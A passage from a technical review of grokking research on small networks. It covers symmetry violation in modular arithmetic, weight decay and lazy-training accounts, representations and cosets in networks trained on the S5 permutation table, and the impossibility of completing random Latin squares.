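Hwang and Park also looked for a level of violation that separates networks that generalise from those that don't. In 20 runs of each task, the runs that reached perfect held-out accuracy were those whose violation fell below a characteristic level. They call this level a soft threshold because the separation is not perfectly sharp.

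The main text and the appendix describe the plots behind this result differently. In the main text, a point's colour shows whether the run *eventually* generalised, so a low violation might predict later success. In the appendix, which plots the largest violation in any single instance, the colour shows whether the run had generalised *by that point in training*. In that case, the plots show only that low violation and perfect accuracy occur together. If the plots include early stages of training, the second description also fits the clean separation better, because a run that later generalises still has a high violation just after memorising.

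### Why abelian structure leads to a closed helix

Hwang and Park also offer a proof that commutativity and associativity lead to the observed shape. If the numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced marks on a loop of string, and addition also works for the points between the marks, then the loop is a connected, one-dimensional abelian group with no loose ends. By a standard theorem, every such group has the structure of a circle, on which adding a fixed amount rotates every point by the same angle.

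The loop can wind around a circle once, twice or any other whole number of times, and addition still becomes rotation. The frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found are these numbers of turns. As the input number increases, its point moves around all of the network's circles together and returns to its start after 113 steps, so the full curve is a closed helix. The curve looks like a circle in the two directions that belong to any one frequency.

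Other operations give the same circular shape once the numbers are in a suitable order. For multiplication modulo 5, leaving out 0, repeated doubling from 1 gives 1, 2, 4, 3 and then 1 again. If the numbers are placed evenly around a circle in that order, multiplying two of them adds their angles. For x + xy + y, the network can do the same after adding 1 to each number. For (x + y)², it can use the ordinary circle for addition and then square the result.

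The proof assumes that the numbers lie on a continuous one-dimensional loop, which commutativity and associativity alone do not guarantee. A lookup table could have 113 embeddings that are all equally far from one another, which is also compatible with addition. This arrangement is even a closed helix that uses all 56 frequencies at equal strength. The proof therefore still has to explain why trained networks use so few frequencies, and for this Hwang and Park rely on weight decay or some other pressure towards simple representations.

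Their results for the other two families also assume a low-dimensional space. For comparisons, the proof starts by assuming that people are placed on a line, with each pair of neighbours in the right order. The complete ranking then follows from the ordinary properties of numbers, whatever the network has learned.

### When low violation amounts to knowing the rule

Low violation is evidence that a network has learned a rule only if the network also fits its training examples. The operation x + y + 1 is commutative and associative, as is a constant output, but it gives the wrong answer to every sum. A network that put every pair of vertices at distance 0 would satisfy the triangle equality, and one that rated every comparison as fifty-fifty would satisfy the condition on log-odds.

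If it does fit them, however, associativity determines almost all the held-out answers. Suppose that 30 + 50 is missing from the training set, but 10 + 20 = 30, 20 + 50 = 70 and 10 + 70 = 80 are in it. A network that fits these three sums and obeys associativity must answer 80, since (10 + 20) + 50 = 10 + (20 + 50). Apart from the two splits that use 0, there are 111 ways to split 30 like this modulo 113. If the training set is a random 30% of the table, each split has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of having all three sums in it. About 95% of held-out sums will therefore have at least one split that works. Counting the ways of splitting the second number as well raises the figure above 99%, and the sums derived in this way help to determine the rest.

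Fitting the training sums and obeying associativity everywhere therefore almost logically implies that a network has learned addition. The threshold in the appendix comes close to this condition, because a low maximum violation rules out any large violation, just as perfect accuracy rules out any wrong answer. The experiment shows that networks reach this state through ordinary training, but it cannot show that the symmetry came first and the right answers followed.

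Transitivity determines fewer answers than the condition on log-odds does. If Ann is directly below Ben in the ranking by age, nobody is between them, so no chain of "younger than" relations can determine which of them is younger. The condition on log-odds can, because it ties every answer to a score for each person. This measure's success is therefore partly evidence that networks learn such scores, which is more specific than learning transitivity.

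A learner that acquires only part of a symmetry is a more revealing case. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied Recursive Feature Machines, which are not neural networks. These machines predict an answer from a new input's similarity to the training examples, then adjust which features count towards similarity, and repeat. For addition modulo a prime p, Tomàs and colleagues describe a group of 2p changes that preserve the answer. The group contains the swap of the two numbers, the shifts that add k to one number and subtract k from the other, and their combinations. These changes connect every pair of cells with the same total.

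Tomàs and colleagues trained the machine on 98% of the addition table modulo 61, leaving out only the 61 doubles, such as 3 + 3. It got every double wrong. Every training cell had its mirror image in the training set, as 3 + 5 has 5 + 3, and the learned features encoded only this swap. A double is its own mirror image, so the swap doesn't link it to any training cell. When they removed just one more cell at random, which broke the mirror symmetry of the training set, accuracy on the held-out cells rose to 98%. Removing mirrored pairs did not help, however many they removed. A variant of the machine with a different similarity function needed more random removals, and reached 91% after they had removed 200 cells.

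In another experiment, they trained the machine on a random half of the table modulo 29, but started it with features that encoded only the swap. It correctly answered exactly those held-out sums whose mirror image it had seen, which are the only ones that can be worked out from commutativity alone. A mirror-symmetric training set does not always limit generalisation in this way. When the machine started with features for a different reflection of the table, it learned from the set without doubles and answered all the doubles correctly.

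### Adding the symmetry to the training

If learning the symmetry brings generalisation, encouraging it should make networks generalise sooner. Hwang and Park added the symmetry violation to the training loss, weighted equally with the ordinary loss. Networks then consistently reached perfect held-out accuracy in fewer steps, across tasks and random starting weights. Three penalties that favour simple or smooth embeddings also helped, but less. Grokfast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the training signal, sped up some tasks and delayed others.

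Hwang and Park do not say that they restricted the symmetry loss to training inputs, so part of the gain may come from extra information about held-out sums, as with Tan and Huang's penalty. The calculation above shows that nearly all the held-out answers can be derived from known ones using associativity.

For graphs and comparisons, the loss can directly reveal facts about the true answers. Hwang and Park use those answers to choose triples, so the loss depends on which vertices lie between which others, or on the true order of three people. When the training set contains only 20% of the comparisons, the network is supposed to work out many of these orders itself. A similar difficulty arises for (x + y)². Its associativity identity requires someone to enter the sum x + y as an input, because the network outputs only the square, which is the same for sums of 3 and −3.

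Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, ran a more controlled experiment. He trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, with an extra loss that pulled together the internal representations of sums in the same group and pushed apart those of sums in different groups. This loss used only training examples. He varied the grouping but kept the form of the loss the same, to separate the effect of the grouping from the effect of adding an extra loss. He tested two more groupings in a companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026).

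| Sums that the extra loss grouped together | Runs that generalised | Typical effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 10 of 10 | Baseline |
| Same value of a + b | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times faster at the strongest setting |
| Same value of a − b | 14 of 15 | No gain |
| Mirror images, a + b and b + a | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times faster |
| Numbers of similar size | 1 of 15 | Rarely generalised in time |
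| Random groups | 0 of 20 | Never generalised in time |

The result for mirror images is the best evidence that a symmetry can speed up generalisation. Only 31% of the training sums had their mirror image in the training set, and the extra loss applied only to these pairs. The training set already included the answers to both sums in each pair, so the extra loss added no information about held-out answers. The gain in Howe's experiment must have come from how the network represented sums it had already seen.

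Even this result does not isolate the effect of swapping the inputs, because mirror images have the same total, so the loss also trained the network to represent sums with equal answers alike. A control with the same small number of pairs that have equal totals but are not mirror images, such as 2 + 4 and 1 + 5, would show whether commutativity has a separate effect. Howe's results come from one prime and one share of training data, with only a few runs in some conditions.

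The other groupings suggest that the kind of feature a grouping encourages matters more than whether the grouping is correct for addition. Most networks still generalised when sums were grouped by a − b, which is wrong for addition. Howe's explanation is that addition and subtraction both need circular features, and the network only has to combine the angles differently. Circular features don't help to group numbers by size, and random groups can only be memorised, so these two groupings pushed the network towards features that don't help it to add.

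Changing the loss can also have several effects at once, unlike intervening on the embeddings of a trained network, which researchers have tried on permutation groups. Howe's extra loss made the weights much larger. When he trained networks without it but forced their weights to grow by the same amounts, none of 15 runs generalised, so larger weights cannot explain the benefit. Keeping the weights small also had a strong effect. With the total size of the weights fixed at a low value, the mirror-image loss made generalisation 17 times faster than the ordinary baseline. Howe found that networks without the extra loss were just as fast at the best fixed value, but far slower at larger values. Weight size mattered much less with the loss that groups sums by a + b.

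### Weight decay, efficiency and lazy training

The influence of weight size fits older explanations, which attribute grokking to the training process rather than the task's symmetry. In one set of experiments on a task modulo 97, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that none of ten runs generalised at weight-decay strengths of 0.001 and 0.01. All ten did at each tested strength from 0.1 to 1, and the average time to generalisation fell sixfold within that range. Only three runs generalised at a strength of 2, and none did at 5. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compares networks of different depths and designs, and likewise concludes that weight decay is the dominant control over whether and when grokking occurs.

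*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) proposes a reason for the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. Once a network fits its training data, its weights can still change in many ways without altering its training answers. The ordinary loss no longer pushes the weights in those directions, so only weight decay moves them, slowly. Some of these changes affect the network's answers to new questions. In experiments on modular addition, the delay varied with the training settings as the theory predicts.

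Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the drift should lead to a rule. They compare a circuit that memorises with one that generalises (a circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into answers). A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. The memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the generalising circuit answers new examples without changing. Above a critical amount of data, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Grokking occurs if the network also learns the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

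Varma and colleagues confirmed a prediction of this account. When they continued training a network that had already grokked, but on much less data than the critical amount, it lost its ability to answer held-out questions, an effect they call ungrokking. Near the critical amount, they also saw a network improve late in training but stop at 83% held-out accuracy. The task and its symmetry did not change, so the symmetry alone cannot explain why the network stopped using the rule. Hwang and Park could reply that a smaller training set contains fewer of the linked examples from which a network learns the symmetry. Both explanations then depend on the amount of data, but only the efficiency account predicted the reversal.

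Besides weight decay, lazy training can also produce a delay, according to Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network trains lazily if its weights change so little that the features it extracts from the input stay as they were at the random start. It fits the training data by recombining those features, which is often not enough for new inputs. In the later, "rich" phase, the features change. Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, small changes in the weights produce large changes in the answers, so the network stays lazy for longer. As they lowered the constant, the delay shrank and then disappeared in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

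Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. This contradicts the idea that a network generalises because its weights shrink. The two accounts can still be combined. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), training first moves quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift.

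*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* proves that grokking can happen without weight decay. In its setup, one input number determines the correct label, and many others are random noise. The model can quickly fit most of its training examples using the noise, while the useful number starts weak and takes much longer to dominate. If there are clearly fewer noise inputs than training examples, the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of the useful number. Too much weight decay can stop the model from ever reaching the target accuracy.

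That task has no counterpart to commutativity or associativity. The model could be said to acquire a symmetry in a broad sense, because changing the noise leaves the right answer unchanged. Any rule that ignores part of its input has a symmetry in this sense, and acquiring it just means learning what to ignore.

Hwang and Park respond to the weight-decay account by citing the run in which their network generalised without weight decay. That run used a two-layer network without attention, trained on 80% of the table, whereas their main experiments on modular arithmetic used a transformer trained on 30%. With 80% of the table, commutativity alone would be enough to fill about four fifths of the held-out cells. The run shows that weight decay isn't necessary when data are plentiful, but it doesn't show whether their transformer could have generalised without it on 30%, where weight decay should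 matter more according to the efficiency account.

In the same two-layer setting, adding the symmetry loss made generalisation up to a hundred times faster. The loss also helped when Hwang and Park varied the output constant and the size of the starting embeddings. They regard the two kinds of explanation as complementary because the training settings influence when a network stops relying on memorisation, and the symmetry determines what kind of solution it moves towards. This is plausible, since weight decay favours small weights on every task and cannot by itself explain why addition leads to a circle and a comparison of heights and weights leads to a grid.

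It is also a more modest claim than the one in their preprint of March 2026, which presents symmetry as "the key factor" that takes networks beyond memorisation. Hwang and Park's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls it "a central mechanism". The preprint's abstract also describes a diagnostic that "anticipates" generalisation, while the conference version has a "criterion" for it. But the conference abstract still calls symmetries "the key drivers of grokking", and the summary for lay readers keeps "the key factor". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because researchers can create or remove the delay by changing the weight decay or the output constant without changing the task's symmetry.

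## Permutation groups: computing the learned structure before training

On an addition table, a network can answer some held-out questions by treating a + b and b + a alike. This shortcut fails for rearrangements of objects, because the order of two rearrangements usually matters. If you swap the first two of three books on a shelf and then the last two, the books end up in a different order than if you start with the last two.

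The 120 ways of rearranging five objects, called permutations, form a group known as S5. The product ab is the permutation that results from applying b and then a. The network receives a and b and has to predict ab. The full table of products has 14,400 cells, one for each ordered pair of permutations, and Power and colleagues used it in the first grokking experiments.

This table has a symmetry in the strict sense. If you replace a with ga (a followed by another permutation g) and b with bh (h followed by b), the answer changes from ab to g(ab)h, much as adding 1 to one number adds 1 to a sum. Such changes can turn any cell into any other, so all 14,400 cells form a single orbit. To exploit this symmetry, however, a network must compute ga and bh, which are themselves entries in the table it is still learning.

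### Permutations as matrices

A representation of a group assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. The simplest useful representation of S5 is the sign. Swapping two objects at a time can produce any permutation, and the number of swaps for a given permutation is either always even or always odd. The sign representation assigns 1 to the 60 even permutations and −1 to the 60 odd ones. Two odd permutations combine into an even one, just as −1 times −1 is 1.

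A larger representation uses 5 by 5 matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a point in the same way the permutation shuffles the objects. It splits into two parts because no shuffle moves a point whose five coordinates are all equal. These points form a line, and removing that direction leaves a four-dimensional space. There, the permutations rearrange five evenly spaced points, just as permutations of three objects rearrange the corners of a triangle. The 4 by 4 matrices that move these points make up the standard representation, which is irreducible because no choice of coordinates splits it further.

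S5 has seven irreducible representations, which take the place of the frequencies in modular addition. A representation that uses d by d matrices has d² entries in each matrix, and the values of d² for the seven representations add up to 120, the number of elements in the group.

| Irreducible representation of S5 | Matrix size | Entries (d²) | Different matrix for every permutation? |
|---|---|---|---|
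| Trivial (always 1) | 1 by 1 | 1 | No |
| Sign | 1 by 1 | 1 | No |
| Standard | 4 by 4 | 16 | Yes |
| Standard times sign | 4 by 4 | 16 | Yes |
| Two five-dimensional ones | 5 by 5 | 25 each | Yes |
| Six-dimensional | 6 by 6 | 36 | Yes |

Representations also provide a way to score candidate answers. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal) is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The score of a candidate c is the trace for ab combined with the inverse of c, which equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and no other candidate scores more than 2, because two different permutations of five objects can agree on at most three of them.

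### Representations or cosets?

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on 40% of the S5 table and proposed that the networks carry out this calculation. In their account, the embeddings supply the matrices of a and b, the hidden neurons multiply them, and the last layer computes the trace for each candidate. The method that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition is the same calculation with rotation matrices.

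In the network they studied most closely, the sign and standard traces together explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When they deleted the standard matrix of ab from the activity of the hidden neurons, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.8 produced by giving all 120 answers the same probability. Deleting the sign of ab raised the loss only to 0.0009.

Networks learned different representations in different runs. Over 50 random starts, they learned the sign and standard representations most often, the other four-dimensional representation (standard times sign) and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and the six-dimensional one never. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the choice to depend on dimension, so they could not explain why networks preferred the standard representation to standard times sign, which has the same dimension.

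Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for those of the sign, which are single numbers. They explained the networks using subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. For example, the 24 permutations that leave place 1 untouched form a subgroup. Combining each member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. The cosets of this example subgroup divide the 120 permutations into five sets of 24. Depending on the order of combination, the permutations in a set either all put the same object in place 1 or all send the object from place 1 to the same place.

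One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Permutation b comes first and moves this object to some place k, and a then moves the object in some place m to place 1. So ab moves the object from place 5 to place 1 only if k = m. Permutation b adds 2k − 6 to the neuron's input and a adds 6 − 2m, so the total is 2(k − m), which is zero exactly when k = m. The neuron also outputs zero for negative inputs, so a second neuron with opposite signs is needed to tell k = m from k < m. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of places, and their results identify every permutation without any matrix multiplication.

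To test this, Stander and colleagues altered 128 trained networks. Flipping the sign of a's contribution to every neuron reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both contributions left it at 100%, as the account predicts. Replacing the neurons' cut-off at zero with an absolute value, which supplies the partner's contribution, lowered the loss. They also explained that the scores resemble traces because the trace in the standard representation counts the objects that ab and c send to the same place, which amounts to counting the cosets they share.

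According to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how they work together. The standard representation has five points that trade places. Each neuron uses one of these points for a and one for b, and its input measures how far the permutations move the points along a fixed direction. The permutations that leave a point in place form a subgroup, so the neuron's weights are constant on cosets. The points lie in the space of the standard representation, so the weights also belong to that representation alone.

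A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of points. Its score for a candidate depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so the circuit treats every cell of the table the same way, whether or not the cell was in the training set. This is the two-sided symmetry of the table, which nobody built into the network.

The account also resolves the puzzle about the twins, because standard times sign needs at least ten points and therefore 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues found that ranking the representations by the number of points they need gives the order of popularity that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They also repeated the alterations of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account cannot hold, and the results went in the same direction. Passing such tests is therefore only weak support for an account, although failing them can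 refute it.

### Which subspaces the symmetry allows

These accounts come from studying networks after training. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) instead used the table to compute where a network should end up, then tested whether it got there. They hypothesise that the delay before generalisation is the time a network takes to find a particular subspace, a lower-dimensional part of a larger space.

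The larger space has 120 dimensions. Each permutation has an embedding, and taking the first number from every embedding gives a list of 120 numbers, which is one point in this space. The second numbers give another point, and so on. An irreducible representation with d by d matrices occupies d² of the 120 dimensions, and Jeong and colleagues call this part its block. The following matrix keeps the part of a list that lies in the block and removes the rest:

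P = (d/120) × the sum over all permutations g of χ(g) × R(g).

Here χ(g) is the trace of g in the representation, and R(g) is the matrix that moves the entry for each permutation x to the position of gx. Both can be computed from the multiplication table, so P is available before training.

The two-sided symmetry then narrows the candidates. Replacing every a by ga and every b by bh renames the elements without changing the task, so a subspace that suits the task should stay the same under every such renaming. Jeong and colleagues prove that only subspaces made of whole blocks stay the same. S5 has seven blocks, which can be combined in 128 ways, so this leaves 128 candidates out of infinitely many subspaces. Symmetry on one side alone would also allow parts of blocks.

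Two further requirements define what they call the right subspace. The set of blocks must be faithful, meaning that only the identity permutation has the identity matrix in every block. The sign block alone fails because it assigns 1 to all 60 even permutations. The subspace must also be complete, meaning that it contains each chosen block in full. A candidate's score is calculated by multiplying entries of the matrices for a and b, so a missing entry removes every term that uses it. Part of a block may still give each permutation its own embedding, but it does not allow the exact calculation.

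The smallest right subspaces are the standard block and its twin, with 16 dimensions each. The theorem is about the task, so it doesn't guarantee that training will end in either subspace. A wide enough network could complete the table from any embeddings that are distinct for each permutation.

### Giving the network the right subspace

Jeong and colleagues trained the same kind of network as the earlier teams on 40% of the S5 table and held out the other 8,640 cells. All twenty ordinary runs fitted the training set by step 390. They took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95% held-out accuracy, with a range of 27,600 to 160,500.

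| What the researchers did to the embeddings | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Generalised after a median of 64,050 steps |
| Confined them to the right subspace throughout training | Generalised after a median of 150 steps |
| Projected them into it once, before training | Generalised after 240 to 270 steps |
| Rotated them towards a random subspace of the same size before training | No speed-up |
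| Confined them to a random subspace of the same size | Never fitted the training set |
| Confined them to half of a block | Never generalised |

The rotation towards a random subspace is the most informative control, because those networks trained normally and still gained nothing. Confining the embeddings to a random subspace is a harsher test, but a network that cannot fit its training set gives little evidence about what generalisation requires.

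Jeong and colleagues computed the subspace from the complete table, including the held-out cells, which gave the network information it would otherwise have had to work out. The drop to 150 steps therefore does not show how fast a network could infer the rule from its training data. The researchers acknowledge this and use the subspace to study the delay, not as a training method. A similar objection applies to the symmetry loss of Hwang and Park.

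A partial head start also helped. Let α be the alignment, the share of the embeddings' squared size that lies in the right subspace. A random start has an α of about 0.133, or 16/120. Before collecting the data, the researchers listed five possible formulas for how the time to generalise depends on α at the start. The best fit was

steps = t₀ + C × α⁻ᵖ,

where t₀, C and p are constants. When they fitted this formula only to runs with a head start, it predicted 63,158 steps for ordinary runs, 1.4% below the actual median. The other four formulas were off by at least 29%. The value of p was 3.2 for one set of random seeds and 4.4 for another, so the shape of the curve is better established than its exact numbers.

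The delay also shrank sharply on twelve groups with up to 720 elements and in transformers with one to twelve layers. On five other random training sets from the S5 table, ordinary networks took a median of 73,000 to 85,000 steps, while confined networks still took 150.

Moving the embeddings during training is a more direct test of the hypothesis. Rotating them towards the right subspace at step 5,000 shortened the delay in all five runs, typically by a factor of 2.2. The same rotation at step 30,000 shortened it by a factor of only 1.4, presumably because training had already moved the embeddings part of the way. Rotating them away from the subspace did not lengthen the delay, because training undid the change within 1,400 steps. Low alignment therefore does not always mean that a long delay remains.

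In experiments that varied weight decay and the amount of random noise in training, the delay still ranged from 45,700 to 137,600 steps, mostly because of weight decay. The advantage of a head start stayed nearly the same. This supports the compromise that Hwang and Park proposed, in which the task's symmetry determines the structure a model learns, while the training settings influence when the model learns it.

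### The sign block and the accuracy ceilings

Jeong and colleagues also removed the right subspace by confining the embeddings to unfaithful blocks. In the sign block, all even permutations share one embedding and all odd ones share another. The network can then compute whether the answer is even or odd, but it has to guess among the 60 permutations of that parity, so its accuracy over the whole table cannot exceed 1/60. In general, if K elements have the identity matrix in every available block, the maximum accuracy for multiplication is 1/K. It can be higher for an operation such as the commutator, a⁻¹b⁻¹ab, because some answers occur more often than others.

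They tested 163 combinations of a group, an operation and an unfaithful set of blocks. Accuracy levelled off an average of 3.0% from the predicted ceiling, and never more than 20% from it. When they confined the output weights as well, they could predict the exact number of correct answers. With only the sign and trivial blocks left, all ten S5 networks got 149 of the 8,640 held-out cells right, and without the sign block they got 75.

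No network could have beaten these ceilings, because a network must treat permutations with identical embeddings the same way. The experiment confirms that training gets close to the best possible guess, which is a weaker result than the drop to 150 steps. Jeong and colleagues say that the claim that the delay is a search rests on the timing experiments, not the ceilings.

The sign block is more useful for understanding ordinary training. In the twenty untouched runs, the researchers split the networks' scores into a structured part, built from the group's blocks, and a remainder that reproduced the memorised answers. At step 10,000, the sign block made up 96% of the structured part. For much of the delay, the networks therefore had a regular mathematical structure that could not raise their accuracy above 1/60. The standard block grew during this time but overtook the sign block only near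 the end. The memorised part then reached zero, and held-out accuracy completed its jump.

Chughtai and colleagues had seen the same order. In their main network, the sign appeared after about 250 passes through the training set and the standard representation after about 50,000. Smaller networks also learned the sign early, including some that never generalised. Learning the sign takes only two neurons, and knowing it halves the number of possible answers.

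### Limits of the search account

When the ordinary networks generalised, their median alignment with the right subspace was only 0.545. It rose to 0.905 by the end of training, but eight of the twenty runs finished between 0.33 and 0.58 and still generalised fully. Part of the shortfall may be harmless, because embeddings can contain other complete blocks. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, for example, the sign accounted for 7% of the embeddings. Even so, in most of these runs a researcher who waited for a nearly perfect match would have been late to conclude that the network had learned the rule, and in some they would have wrongly concluded that it had not.

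All twenty runs learned the same one of the two smallest right subspaces, which the earlier teams had also found. Jeong and colleagues do not know why, though a plausible reason is that it uses fewer neurons in Wu and colleagues' account. A small change at the start could alter the outcome, since all ten runs that began with 18% of the embeddings in the twin block learned that block instead.

The long plateau depends on using the whole training set for every step, as these experiments did. With mini-batches, which use a small part of the data at a time, networks memorised and generalised at almost the same time. Measured in passes through the data, the search was about forty times faster and memorisation about three times slower. Even without the plateau, confining the embeddings to the right subspace made networks generalise 74 times sooner. Grokking is therefore a poor guide to whether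 a network has had to find such a structure, because the delay between memorising and generalising can disappear even when the network still has to search.

The method also needs a visible group action, meaning that renaming the group's elements must directly rearrange the network's inputs. If an ordinary encoder first turns the elements into other features, the computed subspace works no better than a random one. The subspace is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

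Evidence that comes only from observing a network needs particular care. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained two-layer transformers on half of the S5 multiplication table and recorded when at least 60% of the neurons in one layer shared the same strongest representation, excluding the sign representation. This happened before the network generalised in all twenty runs, and before it had fitted its training set in ten of them.

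Sivasankar points out that such a lead proves little. In all 179 runs that generalised, across nine tasks, the network memorised its training set first, so anything that changes during memorisation will come before generalisation. When the structure appeared was only weakly related to when the network generalised. An earlier version of the paper, which Jeong and colleagues cite, called this kind of signal a causal precursor of grokking, but Sivasankar has withdrawn that claim. The same caution applies to the rising alignment in runs without intervention, but not to the experiments that changed the embeddings and measured the effect.

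### The same structure with nothing held out

He and colleagues prove that each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation, assuming training on the complete table, as in their work on modular addition. The result holds from almost any random start, and it excludes the trivial representation. If the chosen representation has a mirror-image version, the neuron keeps both.

He and colleagues also prove that the neuron uses this representation with fewer independent numbers than it allows. In a four-dimensional representation, a neuron's weights could depend on 16 independent numbers. After training, each of the 16 is the product of one number from a list of four and one number from a second list of four. The neurons that Wu and colleagues described have the same form, since each combines one point with one direction. The theorem therefore explains much of the structure in individual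 neurons without using held-out data.

The theorem does not guarantee a useful structure. The sign is non-trivial, so the theorem does not rule out a neuron settling on it. For abelian groups without self-mirroring representations, He and colleagues prove that a very wide network gives the right answer the highest score in every cell of the table. For non-abelian groups, they rely on experiments, including one in which the network reached perfect accuracy on a group of 21 elements. They leave training on part of the table, including grokking, as an open problem.

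Which representations a network learns also seems to depend on how it is trained. For permutations of four objects, He and colleagues found that more neurons encoded the larger representations, because random initialisation gives these more weight. Chughtai and colleagues, who used weight decay and trained on 40% of the multiplication table, never found the largest representation of S5 in their networks. Weight decay, which favours small weights, may explain the difference.

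In *Learning Words in Groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) trained two-layer networks on longer expressions, such as aba and a²b, in several groups, using either the full table or part of it. Networks trained on the full table organised their weights by representation, and those trained on part of it did qualitatively the same. The networks trained on part of the table also generalised, often after a delay, if they were wide enough.

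Finding irreducible representations in a network does not prove that the network generalises. Training can produce them even when there is nothing to generalise to, and a network can learn the sign of a permutation but still fail on held-out cells. A proof of generalisation has to show that the circuit is complete and that nothing else in the network can change its output.

Wu and colleagues attempted such a proof for 100 networks trained on S5. From each network's weights, their program built an ideal version with complete circuits. Because such circuits treat all cells alike, checking one cell showed how far the right answer's score exceeds the next highest in every cell. The program then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones, and counted a cell as proven if the difference was too small to change the answer. This did not require knowing which cells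 had been in the training set.

For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% over the whole table. For about half, it gave no guarantee, although testing every cell directly gave an average accuracy of 100%. In many of these networks, the circuits lacked some pairs of points or used a direction that varied from neuron to neuron, so they didn't have the complete structure that the proof required.

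## Random Latin squares: what happens when the table has no rule

Tasks based on modular addition or permutations always have a rule for a network to learn. A control experiment needs a table that looks equally orderly but has no rule, and a random Latin square comes close.

A Latin square of order *q* is a *q* by *q* table of *q* symbols in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column. Every group table is a Latin square. If the row for *a* contained the same symbol twice, then *ax* = *ay* for two different elements *x* and *y*, and multiplying both sides on the left by the inverse of *a* would give *x* = *y*. The same argument works for columns.

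The reverse is false. This Latin square of order 5 is not a group table, even if one renames its rows, columns and symbols:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The square above has an identity element, 0, but it fails the quadrangle criterion, which *Learning Algebraic Structures* (2019) gives as the exact test for a group table. Two rows and two columns meet in four cells, which form a rectangle. If three of these cells match the corresponding cells of another rectangle, the fourth must match too. In this square, rows 0 and 1 meet columns 0 and 1 in the entries 0, 1, 1 and 0, while rows 2 and 4 meet columns 2 and 3 in 0, 1, 1 and 2. In addition modulo 5, every rectangle that starts with 0, 1, 1 ends with 2. A learner can use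 this regularity to fill blanks in a group table, but in a random Latin square it can rely only on the rule that no symbol repeats in a row or column.

Group tables quickly become rare among Latin squares as the order grows. *Lectures on the Calabi-Yau Landscape* (2020) lists 161,280 Latin squares of order 5 and 812,851,200 of order 6. If rows, columns and symbols can each be renamed separately, 17,280 of the order-5 squares (11%) and 6,912,000 of the order-6 squares (0.9%) are group tables. The counts in the lectures are only 120 and 1,440 because fewer renamings are allowed there. At order 97, with the same separate renamings, about 10⁴⁵⁰ of the more than 10¹⁰⁵⁰⁰ Latin squares are group tables.

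### Why no learner can complete a random square

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, prove that as the order grows, no procedure that sees only the training cells can generalise on random Latin squares. This includes neural networks, people and exhaustive search. The proof works by counting tables and uses no properties of neural networks.

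Let N = q² be the number of cells, α the fraction of them in the training set, and τ the held-out accuracy the learner must reach.

1. Once the positions of the training cells are fixed, there are at most q^(αN) ways to fill them in. The learner produces one completed table for each.
2. The learner succeeds on a square only if its table is wrong in at most a share 1 − τ of the held-out cells. There are at most 2^N ways to choose the wrong cells and q^((1 − τ)(1 − α)N) ways to fill them in.
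3. Multiplying these numbers gives the most squares on which the learner could possibly succeed.
4. There are at least (q/e²)^N Latin squares, where e is about 2.718.

Dividing the third number by the fourth gives

chance of success ≤ (2e² / q^(τ(1 − α)))^N.

The bound is informative only if the fraction in brackets is below 1. Its numerator, 2e², is about 14.8. For order 97 with 30% of the table seen and a target accuracy of 0.9, the denominator is 97^0.63, or about 17.9, so the fraction is about 0.83. Raising it to the power 9,409 gives a chance of less than 1 in 10⁷⁷⁰. For a target of 0.5, the denominator is 97^0.35, or about 5, so the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative.

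At this order and share of data, the break-even point is a target of about 84%. The formula would rule out a target of 50% only for orders above about 2,200. It therefore does not rule out a learner that gets half of a random 97 by 97 square right, and only experiments can show whether networks come close to that.

### Why the smallest-weight solutions learn addition

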